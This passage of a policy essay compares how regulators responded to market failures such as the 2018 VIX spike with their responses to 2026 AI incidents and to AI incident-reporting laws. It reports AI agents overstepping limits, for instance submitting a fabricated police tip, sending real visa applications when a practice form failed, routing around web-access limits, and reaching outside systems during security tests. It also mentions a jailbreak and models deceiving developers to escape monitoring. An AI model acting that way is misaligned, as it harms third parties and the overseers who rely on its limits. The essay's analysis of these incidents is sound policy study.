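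Yet the SEC's main stated reason was that investors who hold a leveraged fund for months may be surprised by how far it drifts from its multiple of the index's return, even when trading is ordinary. Suppose an index falls from 100 to 90 and climbs back to 100 the next day. A 2x fund loses 20%, then gains 22.2%, and ends up 2.2% below where it started. This drift is a real problem, but a different one from a feedback loop in the last half hour of trading.

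The SEC then dropped the sales rule. It had received more than 6,000 comment letters on the package, all but seventy of them about that rule, according to the SEC's *Opening Statement on Use of Derivatives by Registered Investment Companies*. In the statement, a commissioner welcomed the rule's removal and attributed it largely to the letters. The public influenced the outcome, but in the opposite direction from the one the first view predicts. Two years after the coverage of February 2018, most of the letter writers were trying to keep a product available.

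Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented when the SEC adopted the package by three votes to two. In the *Statement on the Final Rule on Funds' Use of Derivatives*, Lee objected to the loss of the sales rule and to a last-minute increase in the main limit from 150% to 200%. For a fund whose ordinary investments have a value at risk of 10%, the increase doubled the amount that derivatives could add, from 5 percentage points to 10. Lee wrote that the SEC had set the new limits to have "no impact on funds' existing practices".

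The rule relaxed requirements for many issuers. Crigger (2020), in *Expect More Leveraged & Inverse ETFs*, explained that new funds with multiples up to 2x would no longer need individual permission from the SEC. Existing 3x funds could continue under certain conditions.

### Algorithms got a study

Congress's only action on algorithmic trading in 2018 was to request information. A banking bill that the Senate passed on 14 March required SEC staff to assess the benefits and risks of algorithmic trading, consider whether federal supervision was adequate and recommend any changes to regulations (Congressional Record, 2018). The resulting SEC staff report of 2020 had mixed findings.

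Even the study was probably not a response to the spike. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulation* (2018) notes that a Senate committee had reported the bill on 18 December 2017, seven weeks before the spike. Senators replaced the text in March, but Nelson (2018) describes the additions as banking and consumer provisions, so the study was presumably in the earlier text.

In December 2018, after another run of volatile trading, Mnuchin again blamed high-frequency traders, along with the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading. He promised to have a council of financial regulators examine how the market worked, and shares in exchanges and in the trading firm Virtu fell on the news. But Bloomberg's *Mnuchin Blames Volcker Rule, High-Speed Trading for Volatility* (2018) pointed out that high-frequency trading had been common for over a decade, and that 2017 had been the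 calmest year since at least 1990. It added that the SEC had still not adopted a significant rule to curb the practice, partly because officials feared that changes would do more harm than good.

No US rule on trading algorithms appears to have resulted from the spike. The later measures, the SEC's 2023 rule on FINRA supervision and the CFTC principles that replaced Regulation AT, both had origins that predated the spike.

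The fate of Regulation AT suggests that a prominent public story is not enough to produce a rule. VIX futures and the E-mini are both futures, so the CFTC already had a detailed draft rule on automated trading in the markets involved. The Treasury Secretary had also publicly blamed algorithms twice in one year. The spike may have created an opportunity to adopt the draft, but the CFTC withdrew it in June 2020. Industry opposition and an administration that generally preferred fewer rules probably mattered more than the coverage did. The brief coverage may also have had less influence than the long argument about 2010, since share prices began to recover the next day and most of the ruined investors had knowingly bought a risky product.

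In *Volatility Strikes Back*, a post on the International Monetary Fund's blog, Antoshin, Cortes and colleagues (2018) drew a different lesson than the newspapers did. They agreed that products used to bet on low volatility had amplified the spike. They recommended better tools against excessive leverage, a common definition of leverage for investment funds, and closer supervision of funds' liquidity. They mentioned that funds run by algorithms might sell into a volatile market but recommended no limits on the algorithms.

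### Inverse volatility funds return

The official text that addresses the feedback loop most directly is an approval of new volatility products. In 2020 the exchange Cboe BZX asked to list −1x and 2x VIX futures funds from Volatility Shares. Issuers of funds with these same multiples had been forced to buy at the same time in 2018. SEC staff approved both funds in March 2021, but the commissioners put the approvals on hold and reviewed them from the beginning.

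Opponents, including Better Markets, argued that the funds would rebalance in the way that had worsened the 2018 spike. The company replied that lessons from the earlier failures were "at the very heart" of its design, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action* (2021). The new funds would use an average price over a period instead of the price at a single moment. They would normally rebalance between 3:45 and 4:00 p.m., and together the company's funds would account for no more than 10% of VIX futures trading in any fifteen minutes. If they needed to trade more, they would start earlier or finish later. The commissioners approved the 2x fund on 1 October 2021, and the SEC (2021) also approved the inverse fund.

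These conditions address the right part of the causal chain because they slow a fund's large purchases. Suppose a fund has to buy 50,000 contracts and the market trades 100,000 every fifteen minutes. The cap spreads the fund's purchases over five periods, or 75 minutes. According to the SEC's notice of the staff approval, the company checked trading back to 2004 and expected that its inverse fund would have needed extra time only in February 2018 and March 2020.

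The cap doesn't make the purchases smaller, though, and while the fund waits, it holds a larger bet than it promised. The cap also binds only one company, so ten issuers with the same cap could together still account for all the trading. Because the cap is based on volume, it loosens when a panic drives volume up. The seller in the flash crash also tied its pace to volume, although its program had to keep trading to meet a target, which a cap doesn't require.

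To get SEC approval, the exchange and the company had to show that their plan dealt with the known problem. This gave them a strong reason to study what had gone wrong in 2018, without anyone having to agree on how much algorithms were to blame.

### Two times, or three?

In 2025 the SEC applied Rule 18f-4 to a different kind of product, highly leveraged funds. Fund companies had filed dozens of applications for them during the federal government shutdown that October. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Halts High-Leveraged ETF Plans in Warning Over Risks* (2025) reported that on 2 December the SEC published nine nearly identical letters to issuers including Direxion, ProShares and Tidal, and stopped reviewing funds that aimed for three or five times the daily return of shares, commodities or cryptocurrencies. The SEC reasoned that a fund must compare its risk with that of the asset it tracks, according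 to *SEC Says No to 5x ETFs* (2025). A fund that triples the daily moves of Apple's shares has about three times their risk, which is over the rule's limit.

The limit does more good here than it could have done for XIV. The amount a fund must trade after a given price move is proportional to *L*(*L* − 1), which is 2 for a 2x fund, 6 for a 3x fund and 20 for a 5x fund. After a 10% rise, a 5x fund with $1 billion in assets would have to buy $2 billion of what it tracks by the end of the day. The SEC wrote the rule mainly to protect funds' investors, but where it applies, it also restrains the kind of buying that caused the 2018 spike.

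Rule 18f-4 usually does not cover products that hold only futures, because they fall outside the law on investment companies. This is presumably why the SEC could approve 3x Bitcoin and Ether products on 2 October 2026 (Daodu, *The SEC Approves the First 3x Bitcoin and Ether Funds*, 2026). The products come from Volatility Shares, the company behind the 2021 VIX funds, and they use futures and reset daily (The Defiant, *SEC Clears 3x Bitcoin and Ether ETPs for Cboe Listing*, 2026).

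Seven weeks later, the head of the SEC's investment management division, Brian Daly, ruled out funds that multiply a single share's daily moves by three to five. "The law says 2x; we are stopping at 2x," he told a conference, according to HedgeCo Insights' *The SEC's Investment Management Chief Said 3x and 5x Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* (2026). He also said the SEC's recent consultation on novel funds would not lead to a "big bang". Some issuers dispute his reading of the rule, and others are looking for ways to work within it. In September 2026 Defiance ETFs applied to offer funds that double some shares' moves over a few hours instead of a day, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Wall Street's Leveraged ETF Push Gets New Twist With Hourly Bets* (2026).

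A 3x product requires the same trades whether it is legally a fund, a note or a pool of futures, but its legal form decides whether the 2x limit applies, as it would have for XIV.

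## What officials did after recent AI incidents

The SEC approved its first new rule five weeks after the flash crash. On 9 October 2026, a White House task force heard about an AI incident and, the same day, told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately. It could act so quickly partly because it was not writing a rule. It did not ask for public comment and set no penalty.

Federal officials have mostly dealt with AI incidents through statements, voluntary agreements and laws written for other purposes, while some states have passed new laws on chatbots. Three cases show the range of responses: AI models that misused real websites, two models that the government forced off the market, and chatbots that allegedly harmed minors. The table compares the main responses on the four questions.

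| Response | First proposed | What it acts on | Likely effect on the incidents | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to report incidents | October 2026 | Delay in telling the government and those affected | Notice up to two weeks earlier | National security; protection of government systems |
| Voluntary federal practices | In preparation by May 2026 | Controls, monitoring and reporting during tests | Possibly prevention, if a company followed them | AI systems that act without authorization |
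| June executive order | By May 2026 | Cyber abilities of unreleased models | Little on models already released | Security threats from advanced AI |
| Export-control action | June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two models | Unknown | Unclear; apparently a way around safety limits |
| New York and California chatbot laws | Early 2025 | Talk of suicide; long sessions; users who forget they are talking to a machine | Uncertain | Harm to vulnerable users, especially minors |

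### A false tip and twenty visa applications

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that can browse websites and fill in forms. On 18 July 2026, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, used a Philadelphia police website to offer information it did not have about an unsolved homicide. The police made this public on 9 October, two days after Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic published its own account later that day.

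The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", the company said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

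*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another test, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August, but the department processed none of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these and other cases into four categories: Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

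Anthropic worked out the cause from its own transcripts, the records of what its models read, wrote and did. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company investigated itself and wrote the report, and that it did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had checked. Outsiders could confirm only what had reached them. The police, for example, found the false tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). After Knight Capital's failure, by contrast, the SEC examined the firm's systems and emails and published findings that went well beyond what Knight had announced.

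Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This explains the visa applications well, since the practice form had failed to load, but it explains the false tip less well, since nothing seems to have blocked the model. In that case, Claude had to make up a task and perform it, and nobody had told it to avoid forms. If that is right, training Claude to give up sooner would help prevent failures like the visa applications but not necessarily ones like the false tip.

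The company also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked. That measure covers both kinds of failure. An instruction never to submit forms would have addressed only one specific mistake, much like telling Knight never to reuse a flag.

Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents that year. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases but missed the fourth. It later scanned about 481 million and found no others as severe.

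Yet the instruction to report came in response to the milder October cases. A fake murder tip and bogus visa applications are easy to picture, and government agencies had received them. Both facts probably mattered more than technical severity, which favors the view that officials respond to the public story. But officials had also acted after the earlier incidents, though perhaps not because of them. On 29 September, the White House presented an executive order and an accord with AI companies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

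### An instruction to report, with no penalty

The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's term for advanced AI. In a statement, it complained of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduced the statement in full.

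The word "fraudulent" suggests that somebody meant to deceive. In Stone's terms, the task force told an intentional story about events that Anthropic had described as closer to mechanical, with software carrying on with a task when it should have stopped. The difference affects the remedy, because fraud calls for disclosure, compensation and perhaps the police, all of which the statement mentions, while a model that doesn't stop calls for better limits and monitoring. The statement also demanded "concrete safeguards" but didn't name any.

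The complaint about delay has a similar weakness. Philadelphia's police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) presented this as criticism of the time taken to report it. But Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, so most of the 81-day interval passed before the company knew of anything to report. If it had been required to report at once, the police would have heard at most two weeks earlier.

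Earlier detection would have helped much more. If someone had noticed the visa application in May, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the model sent 19 more in August. Monitoring was the missing control, much as it was at Knight, where staff overlooked the warning emails.

The instruction may also have little binding force. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it. The task force relied on the September accord, which President Trump had called "morally binding", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of building a reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules. It gave itself until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Fischer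 and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

A day after that meeting, the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal document that best fits the technical cause. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including technical controls on what a model can reach, monitoring for unexpected activity, checks that the monitors work, and stronger containment before a company restarts a model. The first three of these would have directly addressed the website incidents.

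Officials almost certainly spent more than a week writing the document. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) records that more than 400 people had met on 14 May to discuss how to handle such incidents, and traces the work to a federal plan from July 2025. In Kingdon's terms, the specialists had a proposal under way before the policy window opened. Unlike the market access rule, their document created no duty that a regulator could enforce.

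The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI system takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, which seems right, because the model left the practice environment it was meant to stay in. The false tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on real webpages and had not prohibited it from using forms, so the tip counts only if inventing evidence for the police broke an "implicit" policy and was significant enough. Most people would say that it did, but a company deciding whether to report itself might disagree.

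The practices also cover near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Reporting them can reveal a weakness before it does damage, but a candid report can also help anyone who wants to sue the company. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. In December the Justice Department took a different approach, saying that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct under existing law (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

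### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models became available again on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

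The first public explanation was that Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safety limits. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* qualified this explanation with the word "apparently". It called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and said it was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold. A jailbreak can be dangerous, for instance if it lets people use a model to break into computer systems. But outsiders cannot tell whether the action was justified without evidence of what the technique unlocked, how reliably it worked and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

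Investigators of the flash crash published a detailed account in 2010, and others with their own data challenged it. Here there was hardly an official account to challenge. The fourth question, about the reason stated in a rule's text, is almost impossible to answer when the public has no text to read.

The use of export law makes it harder to judge how well the response fit the incident. Under US rules, letting a foreigner see controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this theory fits AI models poorly. A foreign user can potentially obtain outputs that a model has not yet produced, but the department has said that potential access is not a release. The government could instead have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. However, in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have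 created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A ban on foreigners also only partly matches the reported cause, because Americans can use a jailbreak too. The complete withdrawal stopped everyone, but that seems to have been more a consequence of the ban than its stated scope. Unless somebody had fixed the weakness or found it less serious than it first appeared, the danger was the same when the models came back nineteen days later.

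### What the June executive order did

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, so the order cannot have been a response to it. He had postponed an earlier signing ceremony in May, and the final text was narrower than many people in Washington had expected, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026).

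The order directed security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies were then to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes the order as authorizing no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security adds that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create such a system lawfully, and that the order did not invoke any.

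The government used a different law, not the order, to compel the withdrawal. It did so ten days after the president had promised a voluntary system, and the models were already on sale. The withdrawal may still have changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. On 26 June OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just had to withdraw its best products.

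The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". NYU Stern's article is more hopeful, because a proper licensing law would need a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous. The June order may therefore turn out to be a useful draft. But because the test and the framework are both secret, outsiders cannot check whether either one addresses the weakness that Amazon reportedly found.

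The officials' decision to act before they had a full explanation is defensible. The exchanges also acted early in May 2010, but they published their proposal and let people comment on it. Commerce could have restricted the models first and published its evidence a week later, with any dangerous technical details removed.

### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

The harms in the third case became public slowly. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. The case received national attention only eight months later, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which let users hold long conversations with invented characters. Garcia alleged that one of these characters had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had designed its product to create such dependence.

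Unlike Birkland's focusing events, these deaths were private and became widely known through the lawsuits. The plaintiffs chose which conversations to quote, which gave them unusual influence over the first public account. Even accurate quotations can leave out much of what a company or a doctor would consider relevant.

Character.AI expressed sorrow, pointed to new safety features and argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case. Google, which Garcia had also sued, said it had not designed or managed the app. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused the deaths.

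In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing safeguards.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a public post that its safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges than in short ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI was best placed to observe this problem, and it described a specific technical mechanism, but the post does not show that the mechanism caused any particular death.

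### Do the chatbot laws act on a known mechanism?

New York passed its law on AI companions in May 2025, before OpenAI's admission. The law requires operators to have a way of detecting talk of suicide and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human.

California's law, SB 243, was introduced in January 2025 and signed that October. It imposes similar duties on suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law restricts sexual content for minors and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year on their crisis referrals.

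The crisis referrals address a situation described in both lawsuits, in which a vulnerable teenager discussed suicide with a chatbot. But OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly gave Adam Raine such referrals. If so, a rule that only required referrals would have changed little. A duty to test whether the safeguards still work after several hundred messages, or to end a conversation in which a minor keeps returning to suicide, might have helped.

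The reminders are based on the idea that users come to believe the chatbot is a person. Sewell Setzer knew that it wasn't, according to The New York Times' first report on his death. People can become attached to something they know is artificial, and a reminder does nothing about that. The three-hour interval is also so long that a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour at a time, five times a day, may never see one.

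An early version of the California bill came closer to regulating the design that Garcia's complaint attacked. It would have required operators to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed this requirement. It is unclear whether it would have been useful, because nobody had shown how much such rewards contributed to the harm.

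The research available in 2025 could not have settled the matter. Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and followed them for four weeks. By the end, people who used the chatbots more were lonelier and more dependent on them. However, participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. The study also included no minors.

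The laws therefore responded to a plausible account of the harm before anyone had established its cause. This seems reasonable for crisis referrals, which cost little and are unlikely to hurt anyone. The case for the three-hour reminders is weaker, because legislators could have asked for evidence that the reminders work. California's annual reports may eventually provide some data on referrals, but not on whether reminders change teenagers' behavior.

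As in 2018, a company made a larger change than officials required. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November 2025, before California's law took effect. Lawsuits and bad publicity were probably the main reasons.

States have also turned to laws they already had. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. As in the Knight case, no new law was needed, because existing law already covers claims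 that a company misled its customers. But Knight settled with the SEC over facts that were hardly in doubt, while the courts here will first have to decide what ChatGPT did.

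## Which lessons from market rules carry over to AI incidents

After the flash crash, CFTC and SEC staff could require exchanges and brokers to hand over records of that afternoon's orders and trades. Investigators of an AI incident usually have to rely on the company involved, and the harm may be impossible to undo. Four ideas from market regulation have still entered the debate about AI: records for reconstructing an incident, duties to report, independent investigators, and pauses and draft rules prepared in advance. All four are useful, but each works less well for AI than it did for markets.

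### Who holds the records

The consolidated audit trail is the market precedent for shared records. Orders suit such a database because each consists of a few standard facts: what someone wanted to trade, how much, at what price and when. Brokers and exchanges each keep a copy, so a firm cannot quietly lose the only one.

AI companies keep records too. For a chatbot, these are mainly the user's messages and the model's replies. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software, they also include the pages it opened and the commands it ran. When Claude submitted a false murder tip, Anthropic had such transcripts, but the police had only the tip. Usually only the company whose conduct is in question has the full records, and it chooses their format.

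The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed the main duties on such systems, and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists record-keeping among them. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, already has a power closer to a market regulator's. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the office order a company to provide access to its systems and retain data. The office's inspectors can also copy records and question staff. The power mainly covers products whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

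An order to retain data only works if the data still exist. By the time a company learns of an incident, the evidence is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by act legal, a network of law firms. A voluntary EU code of practice therefore calls for makers of the most powerful models to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, though this need not include every transcript.

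Privacy is the best argument against going further. Privacy objections led the SEC to remove investors' names from the audit trail. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and thoughts of suicide, so a central database of those conversations would be far more intrusive than the audit trail and very attractive to thieves.

A transcript shows what a model did but often not why, and the same model may behave differently if someone gives it the same task again. Knight's engineers, by contrast, could eventually trace the failure to a misplaced counter in old code.

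Investigators could probably reconstruct most AI incidents without a central database, as long as companies had to keep records for a minimum period and regulators could demand them afterwards. The SEC reconstructed Knight's failure from one firm's files. An incident in which several companies' agents set one another off would be harder to reconstruct, because investigators would have to match records from different systems, as they did after the 2010 flash crash.

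### What companies must report

Regulation SCI requires exchanges to report serious system failures to the SEC. The EU, California and New York now have comparable laws for AI, with these terms as of December 2026:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or disruption of critical infrastructure, involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Applies since August 2026, but covers almost nothing yet |
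| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
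| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | State office within the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers almost nothing yet because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had also not published its final guidance on the article by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

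For now, the relevant EU duty is Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Under the code of practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must describe the chain of events and eventually analyze the root cause. California's form requires much less. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it covers the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally.

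SB 53 targets extreme events. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), its triggers include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights if someone is hurt, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

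These laws would have covered very few of the incidents that officials reacted to in 2025 and 2026. The false tip and the visa applications injured nobody, and in the murder case the model deceived the police rather than its developer. No law in the table clearly required a report of the jailbreak that apparently led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, because the jailbreak was a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Claude's break-ins at other organizations during security tests come closer to being covered, since the EU code counts cyberattacks among serious breaches.

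Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine both died before Article 55 applied. If a similar death happened in the EU today, the maker of a sufficiently powerful model would have to report it within ten days of having reasonable grounds to suspect a link. The duty might not cover a company like Character.AI, and California's thresholds would probably exclude a single suicide. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these duties narrow and points out that none requires authorities to publish the reports. In California, the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), although the state will publish a summary each year from 2027.

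Widening the triggers would help, but it would not fix the more basic problem that a company can report only what it has noticed. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). A company that never searches its transcripts will have little to report and will look safer than one that searches hundreds of millions of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, finds the same bias in the figures that companies publish about misuse.

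This problem is much smaller in markets. Outsiders could see Knight's orders moving prices within minutes, so Knight could not have kept the failure to itself. A reporting duty for AI therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, and preferably some outside checks on the monitoring.

### What the public databases count

Because official reports are few and mostly confidential, researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents. The two best known draw largely on news reports. In the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Mengesha and colleagues, who give these totals, warn that such counts do not separate how much people use AI from how often each use does harm and how likely anyone is to report it.

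Suppose people have a billion conversations with chatbots in a year, one in ten million does serious harm, and newspapers cover 10% of those cases. There are 100 cases, and a database built from news reports lists 10. The next year people have twice as many conversations, each is half as likely to do harm, and newspapers cover 30% of the cases. There are still 100 cases, but the database now lists 30. Someone who reads only the database will think the problem has tripled, even though the product has become safer.

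Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the 12 were about individual people. The others were safety tests and broader accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The jump from two cases to at least 10,014 therefore largely reflects what people published in 2025, and is very weak evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous.

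The way entries are collected distorts the databases further. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later may count as a new incident. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the number of articles attached to an incident often reflects one prolific contributor's efforts. One such contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

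Incident databases are most likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzed 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that the databases favor sudden, alarming events over gradual ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Dependence was central to Megan Garcia's complaint against Character.AI, but it was counted as an incident only after her son had died and she had sued.

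A legislator who uses these databases to decide which failures need a rule will be following the public story to a considerable extent, even while citing data. The databases are much better for studying how particular incidents happened, and their totals can usually serve as a minimum count of incidents.

### An accident board for AI

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can visit the site, read the flight and maintenance records and interview staff. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the board cannot make rules, which is the aviation regulator's job. The nearest market precedent is the joint CFTC and SEC inquiry into the flash crash, but those agencies regulated the markets they were investigating.

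Supporters of a similar board for AI want to separate finding the cause from assigning blame. In European aviation, investigators of major accidents collect information that nobody may use to punish people or sue companies, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to bring this approach into the EU's AI rules, with independent investigators and reports that do not create liability. *Beyond Training* argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them.

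Recent events partly support this worry. Anthropic investigated its own website incidents, and the Commerce Department forced two models off the market without publishing its evidence. In the EU, companies also investigate their own incidents. Makers of AI systems, as opposed to makers of the most powerful models, have no specific duty to report what they find, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

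*AI threats to national security* proposes a different arrangement, in which one agency could obtain all the information it needed and order companies to change their security. This would be faster, but an agency that orders the remedy has a reason to favor a cause that its remedy would address. Aviation avoids this problem by separating investigation from regulation.

The protection from liability is the hardest part of the aviation model to defend for AI. The chatbot deaths became widely known through lawsuits. If a board collected the same evidence and the families could not use it in court, they would lose their best means of holding a company to account. A reasonable compromise would protect what employees tell the board but let courts use the original transcripts.

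A board would also have to choose which cases to take. Plane crashes are rare and obvious, but AI incidents may be numerous, and it is often unclear whether AI caused the harm. The transport board already investigates crashes of partly automated cars, but a board for all of AI could examine only a small share of incidents and would be under pressure to choose the ones in the news. *Beyond Training* itself concludes that no existing institution offers a complete model.

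An official finding does not necessarily settle what caused an incident, as the long dispute over the flash crash shows. But critics of the 2010 report could test it against trading data. If nobody else could examine an AI board's evidence, people would have to place a great deal of trust in the board, however independent it was.

### Pauses, drafts and harms that last

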